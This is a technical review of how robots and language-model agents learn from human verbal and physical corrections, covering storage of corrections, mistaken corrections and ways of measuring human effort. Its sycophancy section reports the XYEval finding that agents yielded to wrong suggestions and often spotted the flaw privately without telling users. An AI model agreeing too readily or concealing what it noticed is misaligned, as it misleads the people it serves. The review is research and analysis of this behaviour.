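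Speech loses its advantage over a takeover when the arm responds poorly to commands. Belkhale and colleagues note that if the arm overshoots the bowl when told to "move arm left", repeated spoken corrections can take longer than taking over. *BlenDAgger* (2026) studies an option between guidance and full control that blends the person's commands with the robot's own.

Even when a push is enough to correct the arm's movement, the planner may need a verbal instruction. If someone pushes the gripper away from a row of glasses, the push alone doesn't show whether they want a different object or a wider path. Adding "keep away from the glasses" lets the planner apply the correction to the steps that follow.

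## Storing corrections so that people need not repeat them

Suppose a robot reaches for a mug and misses, and a person says "a little to the left". When the robot should apply that correction again depends on why it missed, which the person's words don't specify. If the camera gave the wrong position for the mug this once, the correction applies only to this grasp. If the mug's handle is on the left, it applies whenever the robot picks up this mug with the handle facing that way. If the camera is slightly askew, it applies to every grasp.

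A correction's scope is the range of situations in which it holds. If the robot stores too narrow a scope, the person has to repeat the correction, while too wide a scope spoils grasps that would have worked. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a request to place things quietly, which should apply to later placements, with a correction to where one object goes, which need not. Lessons from the same job can also stop applying at different times. After a change of tool, a robot may have to relearn how hard to push, while the order of assembly stays the same.

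### Leaving the correction in the prompt

The simplest way to store a correction is to add it to the planner's prompt. In *Don't Yell at Your Robot*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) let people correct a robot arm by pushing it. A program translates the push into words and adds them to the history that GPT-4o reads, for instance that the pot belongs on the stove and not on the cutting board. In a text-only test, the researchers returned the model to a situation where a person had already corrected its action. It chose the corrected action in all 20 trials when the correction had just happened, in 85% of trials after 5 or 10 further steps, and in 80% after 15.

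The drop from 100% to 80% amounts to only four trials. The situation was also identical each time, so the test measured whether the robot could recall a correction, not whether it could tell which situations the correction applies to. Over weeks of use, the history would become too long for the prompt, and a robot would need a way to choose what to keep.

### Notes in words

Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) present DROC in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*. This three-stage system has GPT-4 write short notes about corrections and look them up later.

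1. GPT-4 decides whether a remark concerns the plan ("you should open the drawer first") or a movement ("move a little bit to the right"). For a movement, it also works out the frame of reference. People usually speak relative to the object, so "forward" in front of a drawer means towards the drawer. The system scales "a little bit" to the object's size.
2. After the skill or plan succeeds, GPT-4 rereads the exchange and saves whatever might be useful again, such as a grip position, a pulling distance, a preference, or the fact that the robot has only one arm.
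3. For a new task, GPT-4 picks out earlier tasks with a similar meaning. The program then compares images of the objects and adds the closest match to the prompt.

The images matter because similar instructions can require different grips. "Open the top drawer" and "open the bottom drawer" differ by one word, but one drawer may have a knob and the other a horizontal handle. For the mug, DROC would store a grip position relative to the mug and reuse it for objects that look similar. This works if the correction was needed because the mug's handle is on the left. If the cause was a misaligned camera, the person would have to correct the robot again for each new kind of object.

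Zha and colleagues tested movement corrections on five tasks and repeated most of the tasks with different objects or positions. Three of the researchers gave the corrections. In the first round, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, a method in which a language model writes robot programs and treats each remark as a new instruction. After two rounds, DROC needed few or no corrections.

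Another experiment tested whether lessons about plans carried over to related tasks. For example, while putting scissors away, the robot learned that the user keeps stationery in the white drawer, and it then had to clear a table. The baseline retrieved the old plan without drawing a lesson from it.

| Type of lesson | Corrections on the related task, DROC | Corrections on the related task, old plan |
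|---|---|---|
| User's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot or task allows | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These averages come from seven pairs of tasks with three trials each. Because the researchers chose only pairs where the lesson applied, the results don't show how often DROC would use a lesson where it doesn't apply.

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system that pools corrections from many people in a "skillbook". A language model first paraphrases each remark to remove details that won't recur. For example, an instruction to put the gripper at particular coordinates to grab a handle becomes "move to the door handle". If a remark has a broader lesson, the model adds a second entry that can be retrieved for any task. It turns "You hit the table", for instance, into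 advice to keep a safe height above the table. When a step succeeds, the model also turns the program that worked into a template by replacing fixed numbers with inputs such as the handle's position.

MEMO files each entry under an action and an object, and scores its relevance to a new step as

relevance = (λ₁ × similarity of actions + λ₂ × similarity of objects) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

In an invented example, a robot has to open an oven, and action similarity and object similarity are weighted equally. An entry about opening a toaster has an action similarity of 1.0 and an object similarity of 0.6, so it scores 0.8. An entry about wiping an oven has an action similarity of 0.2 and an object similarity of 1.0, so it scores 0.6. The robot sees the toaster entry first.

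Fifty entries about opening doors would be repetitive and might contradict each other, so between sessions a language model merges entries under the same heading and drops any that conflict with a program that worked.

Twenty people gave 224 pieces of feedback on 20 simulated tasks. Christie and colleagues then tested the robot on five tasks for which it had received no feedback. Its success rate was about 30% with an empty skillbook and 78% with the full one, while the next-best method reached 42%. They then used the full skillbook with a real arm on the same five tasks, and this time people could give up to five pieces of feedback per attempt.

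| Method on the real arm | Success | Feedback per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 88% | 1.5 |
| MEMO without merging | 84% | 2.2 |
| A version of DROC with the same stored feedback | 60% | 2.8 |
| π0.5, a VLA trained on demonstrations | 12% | – |

Each method made 25 attempts, so the first two rows differ by one success. Merging had a larger effect on how much people had to say than on the number of successes.

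### Programs from ordinary speech

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) writes a program that calls tools for detecting, grasping and moving objects. When a run fails, a person says what went wrong in ordinary words, such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". The model compares the remark with a log of the run, finds the step responsible and rewrites the program. It also saves a skill file containing advice and sample code. Before writing any later program, the model reads every skill file in the library, which avoids the risk that a search would miss the relevant one.

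The model sets how broadly a skill applies when it writes the file. In one case, a person told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf. The resulting skill covers any held object and any surface. The robot descends by up to 25 centimetres, stops when it detects a force of about 5 newtons, and only then opens its gripper.

In the human evaluation, six people taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then a pasta box upright on a shelf. After each stage, a vision-language model checked the result, and the robot asked for a correction if the stage had failed. With an empty library, the robot asked for an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. With a library from the same person's previous task, it asked for an average of 0.83, and three of the six people had nothing to correct.

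In a separate condition, nobody could correct the robot on the second task. It failed for all six people without the library and succeeded for four of them with it. With the library, the robot failed on the box for two of the three people who had given only one correction on the cup task, and succeeded for all three who had given more. Chen and colleagues point out that a grasp sometimes works by luck, and then nobody offers the correction that a later grasp would need. They also chose the two tasks because both go wrong in similar ways, so the study gives little evidence about transfer to less similar tasks.

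Chen and colleagues also replaced the person with a vision-language model. They gave each version up to five corrected attempts at each of eight tasks and then ran the final program ten times. Average success was 81% after human corrections and 38% after the model's. Code as Policies reached 18%, and π0.5 reached 36%.

The robot did equally well with corrections from a person or from the model when putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket. On three harder tasks, such as taking bread out of a cluttered box, it never succeeded with the model's corrections and succeeded in 70–80% of runs with a person's. Errors in depth measurement sometimes made the gripper let go too high above a surface. A person could see the gap at once, but it is hard to judge from camera images. People could also use their experience of how objects behave, for instance to tell the robot to close its gripper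 slowly so that a baseball wouldn't slip out. The robot put the baseball in a bucket in every run after human corrections and in 40% after the model's. The human corrections came from an expert, so an ordinary user might have a smaller advantage over the model.

### Training the correction into a network

A note that says "move to the left" is misleading if the target is on the right next time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, give this as a reason to retrain the network that moves the arm, so that it links the better movement to the camera images in which it was better. (Yell At Your Robot retrains only the network that issues instructions.)

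In the OLAF system, a person stops the robot and types a remark. People usually take a second or two to react, so the program assumes the mistake came just before the stop. It gives GPT-4 the remark, the positions of the gripper and the object, and a list of simple changes, such as a step left or a step up. GPT-4 picks one, and the program adds that change to every movement in the moments before the stop. The network then learns to imitate the altered recordings along with its original demonstrations.

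In simulation, OLAF used 50 demonstrations and 100 runs with corrections for each of four tasks. The baseline network trained on the same recordings, with the mistakes left in.

| Training data | Average success on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Original movements | 46% |
| Movements GPT-4 chose without seeing the remark | 55% |
| Movements GPT-4 chose using a detailed remark | 64% |

About half of the gain therefore required only the moment at which the person pressed stop and GPT-4's own guess, without any words from the person. On a real arm with 80 such runs per task, OLAF raised success from 35% to 74% on one task and from 53% to 71% on another, though in those runs the person had also taken over and demonstrated the fix. All of these tests used tasks on which the robot had received corrections, so they don't measure transfer to new tasks.

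In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to need fewer corrections on any task, including new ones. Thirty-five people without a technical background taught simulated robots by chat, while Google's PaLM 2-S wrote the code that set each robot's goals. The researchers then trained the model on 299 successful chats to predict the rest of a conversation, including what the person would say next. In a new chat, the model generates eight possible continuations. The program picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns and runs its first piece of code.

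| Model | Success on unseen tasks | Human messages per successful chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 2.4 |
| Before training, with similar past chats in the prompt | 51.9% | 2.0 |
| Trained to predict the final code | 59.4% | 1.6 |
| Trained to predict the whole chat | 66.3% | 1.9 |

The counts of 2.4 and 1.9 include the person's first instruction, so the number of corrections fell from about 1.4 to 0.9, although the paper's abstract describes the change from 2.4 to 1.9 as a fall in corrections. The researchers also trained the model on chats about three kinds of robot and tested it on two others, where success rose by 31.5 percentage points.

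This training makes the model quicker to act on "a little to the left", but it doesn't record where to hold the mug. Liang and colleagues observe that people mean different distances by such a phrase, and suggest that a model could learn what each user means.

### Storing the reason

If the robot knew why the person wanted the gripper further left, it could work out the scope for itself. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to infer the reason. When a VLA makes a mistake, a person takes over, shows a better movement, describes the problem in a sentence and names the type of correction. A vision-language model then writes a cost for the robot to minimize:

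cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how far the robot is from what the person wanted. The task term keeps the robot from abandoning its task, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the person moves the gripper to the left and says "hold it by the handle". The gate could switch on when the gripper is near the mug, and the correction term could be the distance from the gripper to the handle. If the mug is the other way round tomorrow, this distance will be smallest on the right, because it depends on where the handle is and not on which way the person moved the gripper.

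The program tests the proposed cost against the recording. In this example, the gripper might be 6, 5 and 4 centimetres from the handle before the takeover, and 2, 1 and 0 while the person is in control. The average cost has to be higher before the takeover than during it, as it is here. The program sets its alarm threshold at the lowest value from before the takeover, 4 centimetres, and checks that the cost exceeded it at least once. If the proposed cost fails either check, the vision-language model revises it.

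Later, the program finds the mug and handle in the new scene. When the alarm goes off, the unchanged VLA proposes several movements, a second model predicts where each would lead, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

OopsieRecover used five to eight corrections per task in simulation and three to six on a real arm, with three tasks in each setting. The main baseline retrained the VLA on the same takeovers. In simulation, retraining helped when the robot started from the exact situation in which a person had corrected it, but not when the objects or the room changed. OopsieRecover kept most of its advantage under either change. On the real arm, it completed an average of 61% of a task's stages, compared with 35% for the next-best method, but its lead over the original VLA was not statistically significant when only the objects' positions changed.

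On one simulated task, placing a mug in a coffee machine, OopsieRecover reached 84% success after eight corrections, while retraining reached 28%. The paper reports eight corrections for the retraining result in one place and three times as many in another. Retraining usually needs tens or hundreds of examples, so a comparison with so few favours OopsieRecover.

The researchers also used a single correction to teach the robot to avoid the machine's steam handle. They then steered the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes, and each time the alarm went off and the robot avoided a collision. But every scene contained the danger, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms. The method also can't represent a reason that depends on force or weight, such as a grip that is too weak for a heavy mug.

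### How stored corrections go wrong

| Form of storage | What determines the scope | How to remove a bad correction |
|---|---|---|
| Notes (DROC, MEMO) | Similarity between the old task and the new one | Delete the note |
| Programs (ARCHITECT) | The model's advice on when to use the skill | Edit or delete the file |
| Retrained network (OLAF) | Whatever the network learned from the images | Retrain without it |
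| Gated cost (OopsieRecover) | An explicit condition and a threshold | Change or delete the cost |

Retrieving the wrong note can be worse than having no notes. In MEMO's simulated tests, a robot asked to pour from a can succeeded every time with the merged skillbook but only 40% of the time with the unmerged one, which supplied irrelevant advice. In a milder case, Liang and colleagues found that adding similar past chats to the prompt raised the overall success rate on unseen tasks but lowered the share of those tasks that the robot completed at least once from 81.5% to 75.0%. Past chats seem to help with tasks that resemble them and hinder others. ARCHITECT avoids retrieval by reading its whole library, which will become harder as the library grows, since language models tend to do worse with longer prompts.

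A stored correction can be accurate but too broad. In an example from the survey by Huang and colleagues, pushing harder may be the right repair for a connector that jammed because the fit was tight, but it is wrong if the connector is misaligned. They recommend storing what the robot observed and what happened next along with the correction, so that the robot can check whether a new failure has the same cause. ARCHITECT's rule for putting things down carries a similar risk, because a force of 5 newtons is harmless to a pasta box but might crush a cream cake.

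A condition can also be so narrow that the robot never acts on it. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) stores rules that pair a trigger with an action, and its prompt includes a warning against triggers such as "person picks up the cup". Someone who expects the robot to fetch the cup won't pick it up, so the trigger would never occur. A correction that works at first may also cover only part of what the person cares about. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a remark could fix the robot's behaviour immediately, but changes in the surroundings then exposed mismatches with other preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

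Summarizing corrections saves space but can lose details. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) considers a resident who falls ill, keeps a laptop somewhere new for a while, and then returns to the old routine. A robot that rewrites its notes every night may have lost the old location by then. The paper cites evidence that errors build up when a language model repeatedly rewrites its own memory, and in its own tests, access to past sightings was what helped the robot find things. MEMO's merging improved results over 12 hours of feedback, but months of merging could lose details in the same way. Keeping the original remarks alongside the summaries would let the robot go back to them. It would also help a person trace a bad rule to its source, since mistaken corrections are stored along with sound ones.

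## When the person's correction is wrong

Suppose a robot is about to fetch a mug from the dishwasher, and a person tells it that the mug is in the cupboard. If someone moved the mug an hour ago, the correction replaces a good plan with a bad one. Corrections can go wrong in at least four ways, which call for different responses:

- The person may hold a false belief about the world, such as where the mug is. The robot can go and look.
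- The wording may be vague. "Be careful" could mean "slow down" or "avoid the glasses", so the robot has to ask or work out the meaning from the situation.
- The person's hand may slip, for instance by pushing a joystick too far. Comparing the movement with the person's other corrections may reveal the error.
- The advice may contradict itself, as when someone says "keep away from the glasses" while pushing the gripper towards them. The robot then has to decide how much weight to give the words and the push.

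Many systems don't allow for mistaken corrections. KnowNo's guarantee holds only if people answer correctly. AHCE's questioner can turn an expert's raw advice into a clear plan, but that plan may still rest on the expert's false belief.

### Agreeing too easily

A robot that accepts every correction takes on the person's mistakes, but it will repeat the mistakes people try to stop if it trusts only its own judgement. Language models tend to agree with people too readily, which researchers call sycophancy.

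Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, measured this tendency in non-embodied agents that wrote software, answered exam questions and handled customer service. They added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task and phrased it as an opinion ("I think the issue is in..."). The original instructions stayed in place, so an agent could still succeed by ignoring the suggestion.

All five models did worse on most of the six benchmarks. The largest drop was on command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%, although a different model had written its misleading suggestions.

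Agents often noticed that a correction was wrong but didn't say so. In the customer service tests, the agent identified the flaw in its private reasoning in about 92% of runs, but in 23–34% of those runs, depending on the model, it never told the user. A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced the drop in performance but didn't eliminate it. When users kept insisting, performance usually fell slightly further.

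Agents could recover from bad advice more easily when they could test it. When Wu and colleagues instructed agents to follow the bad advice, the agents still solved 50–61% of one set of programming tasks because they ran the software's tests and corrected themselves. A robot can also learn from a failed attempt, but the attempt may break something.

Every suggestion in these experiments was wrong, so an agent that ignored all advice would have looked ideal. A test needs both correct and incorrect suggestions to detect stubbornness as well as sycophancy.

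### Checking claims with GAVA

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and introduces a method for handling corrections, GAVA (Grounded Advice Verification and Arbitration). GAVA treats a correction as a set of claims that may be true or false.

1. The program splits the correction into separate claims, such as "the saltshaker is in cabinet 2".
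2. It compares each claim with what the agent has observed and marks it as supported, contradicted or unknown.
3. It accepts supported claims and rejects contradicted ones.
4. For an unknown claim, it calculates the expected loss from accepting it, rejecting it, asking the person and inspecting the place. It chooses the response with the lowest loss.
5. After an inspection, it adds the new observation to its records and returns to step 2.

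The program treats a claim as unknown until there is evidence about it. It marks "the saltshaker is in cabinet 2" as contradicted only if the agent has inspected the cabinet and received a complete list of its contents with no saltshaker on it. Seeing the saltshaker somewhere else isn't enough, because ALFWorld can list one object under two overlapping places.

If π is the probability that the claim is true, the expected losses from deciding immediately are

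accepting = (1 − π) × loss from accepting a false claim

rejecting = π × loss from rejecting a true claim

In one game, the agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent has no evidence either way, so π is 0.5. Either mistake has a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting the claim each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a penalty of 0.25, assuming the reply settles the matter, and looking in the cabinet has a penalty of 0.10. The agent therefore looks. It opens the closed cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the claim.

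The saving from looking instead of asking is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, which is the value of information for this choice. Asking becomes less attractive if the person is unreliable. Suppose the person gives a usable reply 70% of the time, and 90% of those replies are correct. If the agent follows every usable reply and guesses otherwise, the expected loss from asking is

0.25 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.47

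Having the robot ask the person is barely better than having it guess immediately, because someone who was wrong about the saltshaker may be wrong again. The contents of the cabinet, however, provide independent evidence.

### Results with paired corrections

Cheng and colleagues took 162 starting points from ALFWorld games and wrote a true and a false correction for each, which named different places for the same object. Each correction came in three wordings (neutral, doubtful and authoritative), which gives 972 corrections in 486 pairs. The agent received the correction before it had seen either place, so it couldn't tell from its observations whether the correction was true.

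GAVA classified every correction correctly, and so did a rule that always inspected. Rules that accepted every correction or rejected every correction were right half the time. When the researchers stopped GAVA from using an object's absence as evidence, it still accepted true claims but could no longer reject false ones.

The perfect score was attainable by design, because the game gives a complete and accurate list of whatever the agent inspects. The observations were symbolic, so the agent received object names and never had to recognize a saltshaker in an image. The corrections also reached the program as ready-made claims, so the three wordings didn't test how well an agent resists an authoritative tone. The study had no human participants.

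Comparing effort is more informative. With a simulated speaker who always gave a correct and useful reply, GAVA needed less effort than inspecting every time, but it did no better than a simple rule that inspects only when looking takes less effort than asking.

#### Using knowledge of where things belong

A person who hears that the milk is in the oven will doubt it more than if the claim were about the fridge. Cheng and colleagues gave GAVA a version of this knowledge by counting where objects had appeared in training games:

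π = (count in the claimed place + 1) / (count in both places of the pair + 2)

If saltshakers had appeared 30 times in cabinets and twice in fridges, a claim that one is in a cabinet would get π = 31/34, or 0.91. The expected loss from accepting the claim would fall from 0.5 to 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 for looking, so the agent would accept it without checking.

In the following tests, the penalty was 1 for each action and 6 for a wrong decision about a claim, and simulated speakers could be wrong or give unusable replies. With this prior knowledge, GAVA's penalty for actions and questions fell by 0.49 per test on the first group of games and 0.60 on the second, or about half an action. It made four wrong decisions in 340 tests on the first group and four in 308 on the second. The next table shows the differences in total penalty for the second group, including penalties for wrong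 decisions.

| GAVA with prior knowledge, compared with | Difference in total cost per test | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GAVA without prior knowledge | −0.52 | −0.71 to −0.25 |
| Always inspecting | −0.58 | −0.77 to −0.32 |
| Accepting or rejecting on prior knowledge alone | −0.64 | −1.28 to −0.17 |
| Prior knowledge and questions, but no inspections | −0.21 | −0.63 to 0.22 |

The last comparison is inconclusive. The alternative method used the same prior knowledge as GAVA and accounted for the speaker's reliability, but it could only accept, reject or ask. Its total cost equaled GAVA's for 63 of the 77 starting points, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether inspecting helps an agent that already knows where things belong and how reliable the speaker is.

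Checking a claim against prior knowledge was also easier for the program than it would be for a household robot. For each claim, the program compared the stated place with the other place in the pair, and one of the two was always correct. A robot in a kitchen would have to consider every drawer and shelf.

Every method completed every task, including the one that accepted all corrections, because a false claim only sent the agent to the wrong place first. GAVA saved effort and reduced penalties that the researchers chose, but these results don't show that it prevents failures.

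### When speech and movement disagree

An agent can't settle what a person meant by a push just by inspecting its surroundings. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a person's movements with their words to work out what they want. Its main example is a car that chooses its path by weighting features such as its distance from traffic cones and puddles.

If a driver steers away from a cone and through a puddle, the car might conclude that the driver likes puddles. When the driver also says "stay away from the cones", a language model marks cone distance as relevant, suggests a change in its weight, and rates its confidence in that change from 0 to 1. Weights for irrelevant features stay almost fixed. For a relevant feature, a simplified version of the update is

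change in weight = (v × d + μ) / (v + 1)

Here d is the effect of the person's steering on the feature, and μ is the change suggested by the words. The variance v equals ((1 − m)/m)², where m is the model's confidence, so high confidence makes v small and gives the words more influence.

In an invented example, a driver says "stay away from the cone" but accidentally steers towards it. The words suggest raising the weight (μ = 1), and the steering suggests lowering it (d = −0.4). At a confidence of 0.8, the weight rises by 0.92, so the car learns to keep its distance. At 0.2, it falls by 0.32, so the car learns the opposite.

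The confidence score measures how precisely the words specify a change, not whether the person is right. If the driver says "cone" clearly but means "puddle", the formula will favour the mistaken words over the correct steering. The score also depends on a language model's estimate of its own confidence, which Pathak and Krishna found uninformative in the smaller models they tested.

#### The user study

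Fifteen people without special expertise used a real steering wheel and a microphone to teach a simulated car. They first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, so the researchers knew the correct weights. QuickLAP's learned weights had significantly lower errors than those learned from steering alone or from an update based only on language. Participants also preferred QuickLAP, but didn't rate it as significantly easier to use or more predictable than steering alone.

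Two participants made the kinds of error QuickLAP is meant to handle. One said "stay away" while steering towards an obstacle, and QuickLAP avoided the wrong change that steering alone would have caused. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone but no coin. These are single cases, and Abi Nader and colleagues did not measure how reliably QuickLAP handles contradictions.

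There is better evidence on vague wording, from simulated drivers whose steering was correct. The average error in the weights was 0.51 with steering alone, 0.28 when the driver also said "Be careful", and 0.17 when the driver instead added "Steer clear of the cone". Even a vague remark helped when the model could interpret it together with a movement.

In QuickLAP's user study, people often gave higher-level instructions such as "move to the right lane", which didn't match any single feature. In those cases, QuickLAP relied more on their steering. Twelve expert users also corrected a simulated robot arm, where QuickLAP and the language-only version had similar errors. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

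### How a robot's record affects corrections

People's corrections also depend on what they expect from the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a physical arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm to a different hole. The robot was heading for the right hole in 25% of attempts for half the participants and in 75% for the other half. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed fixed plans.

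The arm's path also varied. Some paths were direct, some exaggerated the movement to reveal the goal early ("legible" motion), and some started towards the wrong hole. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correction.

With legible motion, people corrected the more capable robot earlier, when an average of 16% of its path remained, compared with 4% for the less capable one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the capable robot and wait longer. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a less capable one the benefit of the doubt.

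The paper also reports how often people made mistakes:

| Measure, as labelled in the paper | Less capable robot | More capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The first and third rows can't both be right. The less capable robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people had missed 11.3% of those 48, they would have left about five failures uncorrected, along with at most the 16 remaining attempts, which were heading for success. At least a quarter of the uncorrected attempts would then have been failures, rather than the reported 4.1%.

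The figures do fit if the two labels are swapped. Missing 4.1% of 48 failures means missing two, which is about 11% of the 18 or so attempts that people left alone. In that case, people missed a larger share of the capable robot's failures (7.1% against 4.1%), as the researchers had predicted. The study is therefore weak evidence that people overlook more of a poor robot's mistakes.

Under either reading, a larger share of the corrections to the capable robot were unnecessary, and a larger share of the less capable robot's uncorrected attempts were failures. Much of this difference comes from how often each robot fails. Suppose a person corrects 95% of failures and 5% of successes. If a robot fails in 50 of 100 attempts, the person makes an average of 47.5 necessary corrections and 2.5 unnecessary ones, so 95% are necessary. If it fails in 10, the person makes an average of 9.5 necessary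 corrections and 4.5 unnecessary ones, so 68% are necessary.

As a robot improves, a correction from the same person becomes more likely to be wrong. The robot could use its success rate to set π, the probability that a correction is right. It should also be cautious about treating silence as approval, especially if it often fails.

### Following consistent corrections more closely

When a person takes over a robot arm, some parts of their movement may matter more than others. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure how consistent people's corrections are in each dimension of movement, such as the angle of one joint. On a phone-charging task, the spread of corrections was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one.

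The system starts with a VLA that proposes a movement and remains unchanged throughout. A person can take over and make a different movement. From these takeovers, a second network learns to predict the correction a person would make to a given proposal and how much that correction would vary in each dimension. A third network then learns by reinforcement learning to adjust the VLA's proposals, subject to a limit on

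deviation = average over dimensions of (robot's movement − predicted human movement)² / variance

Suppose people's corrections typically vary by 1 degree at one joint and 3 degrees at another. If a robot departs from the predicted correction by 3 degrees at each joint, its deviation score is 9 at the first and 1 at the second, so it has to follow the person closely at the first joint but can look for a better movement at the second.

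The table compares this method with the original VLA and with RLT, which also learns from takeovers but doesn't model their consistency. Each success rate comes from 60 trials. The help rate is the share of control steps during training in which a person was in control.

| Task | VLA success | RLT success | BEE success | RLT help rate by steps | BEE help rate by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
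| Hanging a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |

For the charger and the cloth, success refers only to the final, most precise part of the task. RLT also improved to 97% on the charger with about three times as much practice data.

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to see where the gains came from. A version that copied the raw corrections was among the weakest, which they attribute to inconsistency in the corrections. A version with the same limit for every dimension did as well as BEE with the charger but much worse with the snack packet.

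BEE can reduce the influence of an occasional slip, but consistency doesn't prove that a correction is right. If an operator always holds the charger at a slightly wrong angle, the corrections will vary little and the robot will follow them closely. Variation can also be harmless, because several joint positions may work equally well. Estimates of consistency are less reliable where people have made few corrections, so a new robot has little basis for detecting a slip.

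### When checking is worth the cost

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and an inspection always settles the matter, GAVA's rule for checking a claim is

cost of inspection < loss from a mistake × the smaller of π and 1 − π

Inspecting must also carry a smaller penalty than asking. If the penalty is 0.10 for inspecting and 1 for a mistake, the agent should inspect when the claim has between a 10% and a 90% chance of being true. If the penalty for a mistake is 10, the range widens to between 1% and 99%.

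Accepting a wrong correction and rejecting a right one are often not equally harmful. Suppose a person says that a pot is empty and asks the robot to turn it over. The claim is 95% likely to be true, but spilling hot soup has a loss of 100, while wrongly leaving the pot upright has a loss of 1. The expected loss is 5 for accepting and 0.95 for rejecting, so looking in the pot first, at a loss of 0.10, is worthwhile even though the person is probably right.

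Rejecting a true warning such as "stop, there's a child behind you" does more harm than accepting a false one. The robot should stop before it checks the claim, because it could cause harm while checking. GAVA's cost for an inspection would have to include that risk.

An inspection is also worth less if it may not settle the matter. If it succeeds with probability ρ and the agent otherwise has to ask, at a cost of 0.25, the expected loss is

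0.10 + (1 − ρ) × 0.25

This is less than 0.25 only if ρ is above 0.4. A camera pointed at a crowded cupboard may not reach that level if a plate hides the saltshaker. The camera may also mistake a pepper mill for the saltshaker. The formula doesn't cover this error because it assumes a completed inspection gives the right answer. Cheng and colleagues note that a physical robot would need to estimate the reliability of its sensors.

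### Preferences can't be checked by looking

The robot can check a claim about the world, such as "The blue cup is in the cupboard", by opening the cupboard. It can't check "I'd like the blue cup" that way, because that is a preference. If the robot is unsure about a preference, it can ask or consult a record of what the person has said before, though a conflict with the record may only mean that the person has changed their mind.

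Many requests combine a preference with a claim. If someone says "use the blue cup, it's in the dishwasher" and the cup is on the shelf, the robot should reject the stated location and still fetch the blue cup. GAVA can accept one part of a correction and reject another, but Cheng and colleagues tested this only with software checks. In their main experiments, each correction contained a single claim about a location.

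A preference can also depend on a false belief. The person may want the blue cup because they think it's clean. If the robot sees that it's dirty, it should tell them before washing it or bringing another one, because it can't tell from the cup whether they would rather wait for it to be washed or use a different one.

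## Counting the human effort

Studies measure human effort in different ways, so published figures don't directly show which robot will take up less of a person's time. KnowNo counts questions, ARCHITECT counts corrections, and AHCE measures how long experts spend helping. Other studies count the options in each question, time how long people take over control, or ask them to rate their own workload.

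In an invented example, two robots each carry out ten tasks of ten steps. Robot A asks one yes-or-no question per task, which takes five seconds to answer. Robot B asks for help in only two tasks, but each time a person has to steer its arm for four minutes.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Help rate by steps | 10% | 2% |
| Help rate by tasks | 100% | 20% |
| Person's active time | 50 seconds | 480 seconds |

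Robot B has the lower help rate, whether counted by steps or by tasks, but it takes almost ten times as much of the person's time. Someone who hates interruptions might still prefer it, since it asks for no help in eight tasks out of ten.

### When measures disagree

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict from a comparison of two ways to edit a language model's plans for software agents without bodies. Thirteen people from one research lab corrected faulty plans for questions such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. In the basic version, participants could comment on the whole plan or edit a diagram of its steps by hand. The fuller version also let them comment on selected steps and have the model merge or split steps.

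| Average | Basic version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Editing operations | 30 | 45 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (1–7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |

With the fuller version, people needed fewer rounds and found the work less mentally demanding, but they performed one and a half times as many operations and saved no time. Their plans were also no better. Of the 52 tasks done with each version, people got about four fewer right with the fuller one, which is too small a difference to show that the extra tools did harm.

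Participants also checked less as they tired during visits that lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Early on they inspected intermediate results, but later they accepted plausible answers without checking. A count of operations would show the skipped checks as a reduction in effort.

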